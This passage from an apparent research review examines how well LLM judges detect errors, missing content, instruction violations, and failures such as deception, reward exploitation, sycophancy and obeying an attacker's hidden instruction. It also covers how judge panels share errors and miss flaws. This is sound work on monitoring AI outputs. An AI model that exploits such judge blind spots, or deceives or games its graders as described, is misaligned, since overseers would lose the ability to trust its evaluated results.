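*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a similar test with answer keys. Three Qwen2.5 models reviewed 240 lists of acceptable words. Each list was correct, contained two planted wrong words, or lacked two valid ones.

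| Judge | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Valid words removed per correct list | Wrong words added per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 1.1 | 5.5 |

The gap between catching wrong words and recovering missing ones is large, but the second task is harder. The judge can catch a wrong word by selecting it from the list, but to recover a missing word it has to produce that exact word. Models also changed lists that were already correct. The smallest model removed about two valid words from each correct list, and the largest, which recovered the most missing words, added more than five wrong ones.

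Agents' missing actions also fit the explanation. Ghafouri predicted that judges would catch them more easily than wrong values but found the opposite, with a flag-rate difference 0.22 higher for wrong values. But the hardest fault to detect, a misreported value, is visible in the agent's reply.

Some omissions are fairly easy to catch. One example is an answer that does less than the prompt asks. Another is a missing step in a short moral explanation, once the judge knows what kinds of error to expect. Omissions therefore seem easier to detect when the judge can readily tell what the text should contain.

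### The evidence is spread across a long text

If length makes errors harder to detect, judges should catch a smaller share of the same kind of error in longer texts, and a larger share when they check one part at a time. In the test of single requirements, judges did worse on long coding records than on shorter research reports, and several did much worse still when they had to check five requirements at once.

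The evidence from source documents is weaker. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have detected errors about as well with long sources as with short ones, and showing Gemini only the most relevant sentences of a source barely changed its results.

False alarms may also explain part of the apparent effect of length, because they accumulate with the number of steps or constraints even if the judge checks each one equally well.

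Checking each criterion separately may matter less for short texts. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), three language models graded essays, chatbot replies and other short texts, first one criterion at a time and then on all criteria at once. Their accuracy differed significantly from that of Jev, which always reads all the criteria together, in 8 of 27 comparisons with separate checks and in 7 of 27 without them. This evidence is only indirect, but it suggests that checking criteria separately brought no large gain.

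### The judge notices the error but does not flag it

A judge that applies different thresholds to different kinds of error will have different recall for each kind, even if it is equally able to detect them all. In ReaLMistake, different thresholds accounted for much, but not all, of the gap in GPT-4-0125's recall between tasks.

Jev is a more extreme case. One of Guo and colleagues' benchmarks tests whether a detector can recognize when an attacker has tricked a model into granting access. Jev ranked the cases very well, with an area under the curve of 0.95. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 0.10 because it flagged about 5% of the successful attacks. Choosing the threshold on labeled examples raised F1 to 0.93. On benchmarks with more reliable labels, however, adjusting the threshold did not improve results on average.

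A judge can also detect a problem and give it little weight. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) studied this with 21 judges and 50,013 pairs of answers. The judges chose the better answer in each pair and separately compared the two on 87 qualities, such as clarity, factual accuracy and instruction-following. When two judges chose different answers, they still agreed in 86% of the comparisons of individual qualities. This figure excludes two unreliable judges and counts only the comparisons, about a fifth of the total, in which both judges gave a clear verdict that didn't change with the order of the answers.

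When judges agreed on every quality they could be compared on (at least 20 in each case), they still preferred different answers in 28% of cases for answer pairs from the instruction-following benchmark IF-RewardBench. The figure was only 10% for pairs from JudgeBench, which tests whether judges prefer correct answers to incorrect ones. Judges may therefore disagree more about how much a broken instruction matters than about how much a wrong answer matters.

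If judges detected the errors but gave them too little weight, changing the weights should fix the problem. Cao and colleagues tested this by learning weights for the 87 qualities from answers with known labels. Average accuracy across their 17 datasets rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But on IF-RewardBench it rose only from 54.7% to 56.6%, and on JudgeBench it fell from 73.2% to 70.9%. This suggests that weighting is not the main obstacle on either benchmark. The test is imperfect because they had only about 500 or 600 labeled pairs from each benchmark to learn 87 weights.

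The judges also agreed much less on correctness than on most other qualities. When two judges preferred different answers, they agreed on which was more harmful 92% of the time, but on which was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, where chance would give about 50%. This suggests that judges often disagree about whether an answer contains a factual error.

Thresholds don't explain the failures on single clinical notes either, because the judge with the best paired score flagged incomplete and complete notes almost equally often.

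### The benchmarks differ

Apparent differences between kinds of error may be differences between datasets. If so, detection results should vary about as much within one kind of error as between kinds, and the ranking of kinds by difficulty should change with the labels or with the model that wrote the answers. Both patterns appear in benchmark results. On LLM-AggreFact, where every error is an unfaithful claim, one judge's ability to detect errors varied widely between datasets. In ReaLMistake, the ranking of tasks by difficulty depended on which model had written the answers.

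Labels can also measure something other than the error they name. One of Guo and colleagues' benchmarks is meant to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, but its official labels recorded only whether the model's answer was right. On these labels, giving Jev the true answer to each question raised its area under the curve from 0.54 to 0.94. When the researchers relabeled the data by whether the answer had moved towards the user's suggestion, the same information lowered the area from 0.71 to 0.29.

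Jev's median area was also higher on benchmarks with unvalidated labels (0.95) than on those with validated labels (0.87). Most of the unvalidated labels came from other language models. Jev may have scored well there partly because it tends to judge answers the same way those models do, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Whether errors are planted also affects how hard they are to detect. Fox and colleagues' system found an average of 2.0 missing facts in real notes and 1.1 in their test notes, so a judge of real notes has more chances to notice that something is wrong.

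The best-supported differences in detection come from comparisons on the same material, which differences between datasets can't explain. Judges checked the same claims with and without a source. Judges of clinical notes looked for omissions and commissions under the same instructions, and both kinds of error were planted.

### The same judge on several kinds of error

*JudgeProfile* also makes it possible to compare how well the same judge detects different kinds of error. For each judge and dataset, the paper reports the accuracy of the judge's own choices and the accuracy after the researchers reweighted the 87 qualities. Kimi-K3, the largest of the 21 judges, chose correctly 93.5% of the time on JudgeBench, which tests correctness, and 73.8% of the time on IF-RewardBench, which tests instruction following. After reweighting, the accuracies were 80.5% and 65.8%.

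All 21 judges did better on JudgeBench. For Kimi-K3, the gap is too large to be chance, even though the test used only 154 pairs from JudgeBench and 202 from IF-RewardBench. But this doesn't show that instruction violations are harder to detect than wrong answers in general:

- In IF-RewardBench, both answers may meet most of the constraints, and the worse one may break only one more than the other. A pair in JudgeBench may have a much clearer difference.
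- The judges compared whole answers without a list of constraints, and such a list had improved rankings on IF-RewardBench.
- Several judges scored below 50% on IF-RewardBench. Unreadable verdicts counted as wrong, and ties probably did too, so some of the gap may come from judges that did not choose.
- The researchers had selected the pairs using the judgments of one of the 21 models, so the pairs are not a random sample of either benchmark.

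A smaller study, *Unjamming Deferrals* (Farinas, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), tested a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing exams. The chatbot ran on two versions of the same small model, one compressed and one at full precision. Three people and GPT-5.4 scored each version's answers to 43 questions for correctness and for grounding, meaning faithfulness to the university documents. They gave no grounding score for four questions that a filter had blocked. The table shows the agreement (kappa) between GPT-5.4 and the people.

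| Version of the chatbot's model | Grounding | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Full precision | 0.39 | 0.46 |

The judge seemed much worse at assessing correctness than grounding with the compressed model, but better at assessing correctness with the full-precision model. Both tests used the same judge, questions and scoring guide, but the two versions of the model ran on different systems. Chance may also explain some of the change, because there were so few questions. People agreed with each other less on correctness (average kappa 0.60) than on grounding (0.87), so the judge had a less certain standard to match on correctness.

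The judge gave the compressed model's answers an average correctness score of 1.44 out of 2, while the people gave them 1.24. Their grounding scores were almost equal. The judge's leniency towards wrong answers may therefore explain part of the low agreement between the judge and the people.

Guo and colleagues' results for Jev cover more kinds of failure. The next table gives the area under the curve for each kind with at least three usable benchmarks.

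| Failure | Model that wrote the answers | Benchmarks | Median | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a harmful request | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96–0.99 |
| Following an attacker's hidden instruction | Qwen3.5-2B | 4 | 0.96 | 0.23–0.99 |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 4 | 0.95 | 0.93–0.99 |
| Exploiting the grading method | Qwen3.5-2B | 3 | 0.87 | 0.83–1.00 |
| Claims the source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0.82 | 0.62–0.98 |
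| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 4 | 0.81 | 0.70–0.92 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 3 | 0.73 | 0.54–0.96 |

Unsupported claims rank near the bottom by the median, but Jev's scores for them range from 0.62 to 0.98, a range that overlaps with every other row's. A different choice of benchmarks could easily change the order. Each kind of failure also comes from only one model, so a low score may mean that the failure is hard to detect in general or only in that model's answers. The score of 0.23 reflects a bad label. Nearly all the answers in that benchmark obeyed the attacker, but the label recorded whether they had done the attacker's task correctly.

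### Judges repeat one another's errors

Developers often combine several judges in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this adds. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the most common answer among 100 people. Kohli calculated the panel's effective number of independent votes as

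n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, φ would be 0 and nine judges would count as nine. The measured correlation was 0.39, so they counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would count as fewer than 2.6.

The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although a developer would need labeled examples to know which judge is best. Choosing models from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 within a family, and the highest correlation was between a Claude model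 and a Gemini model. Having the judges reason first raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Wrong labels can make judges' errors look more similar than they are, because every judge that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. But the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges on sentences where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on a benchmark with more clear-cut answers.

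Rao and Callison-Burch found that very different kinds of judge can also share errors. They took 84 grades that Jev had given with high confidence but that differed from the human grades. The three language models gave the same grade as Jev in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, compared with about 50% if their errors had been unrelated. Some of Jev's 84 grades may not be errors, because where several people had graded a text, they had usually disagreed.

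Agreement among judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In Kohli's main test, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the judges had erred independently. A common way to save money is to check a case more closely only when the judges disagree, but this can't catch an error they all share. In Zhou and Lin's test with altered numbers, a panel that checked only disagreements against the evidence still accepted 20% of the false statements. A panel that checked every statement it was about to accept accepted no false statements, and used about half as many judge calls as checking everything. But it never reconsidered the statements it had rejected, so 42% of the true statements stayed rejected.

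Using Jev for the cases where its confidence is high and sending the rest to a language model had a similar limitation. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests with inexpensive language models, this raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with the threshold chosen in hindsight. But on seven of the nine datasets, such a system matched the best language model at less than half the cost.

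Some panels are less redundant. The three leading judges that checked requirements in coding runs shared only about a fifth of their mistakes. In the health-record study, however, adding a rule-based checker helped more than adding judges.
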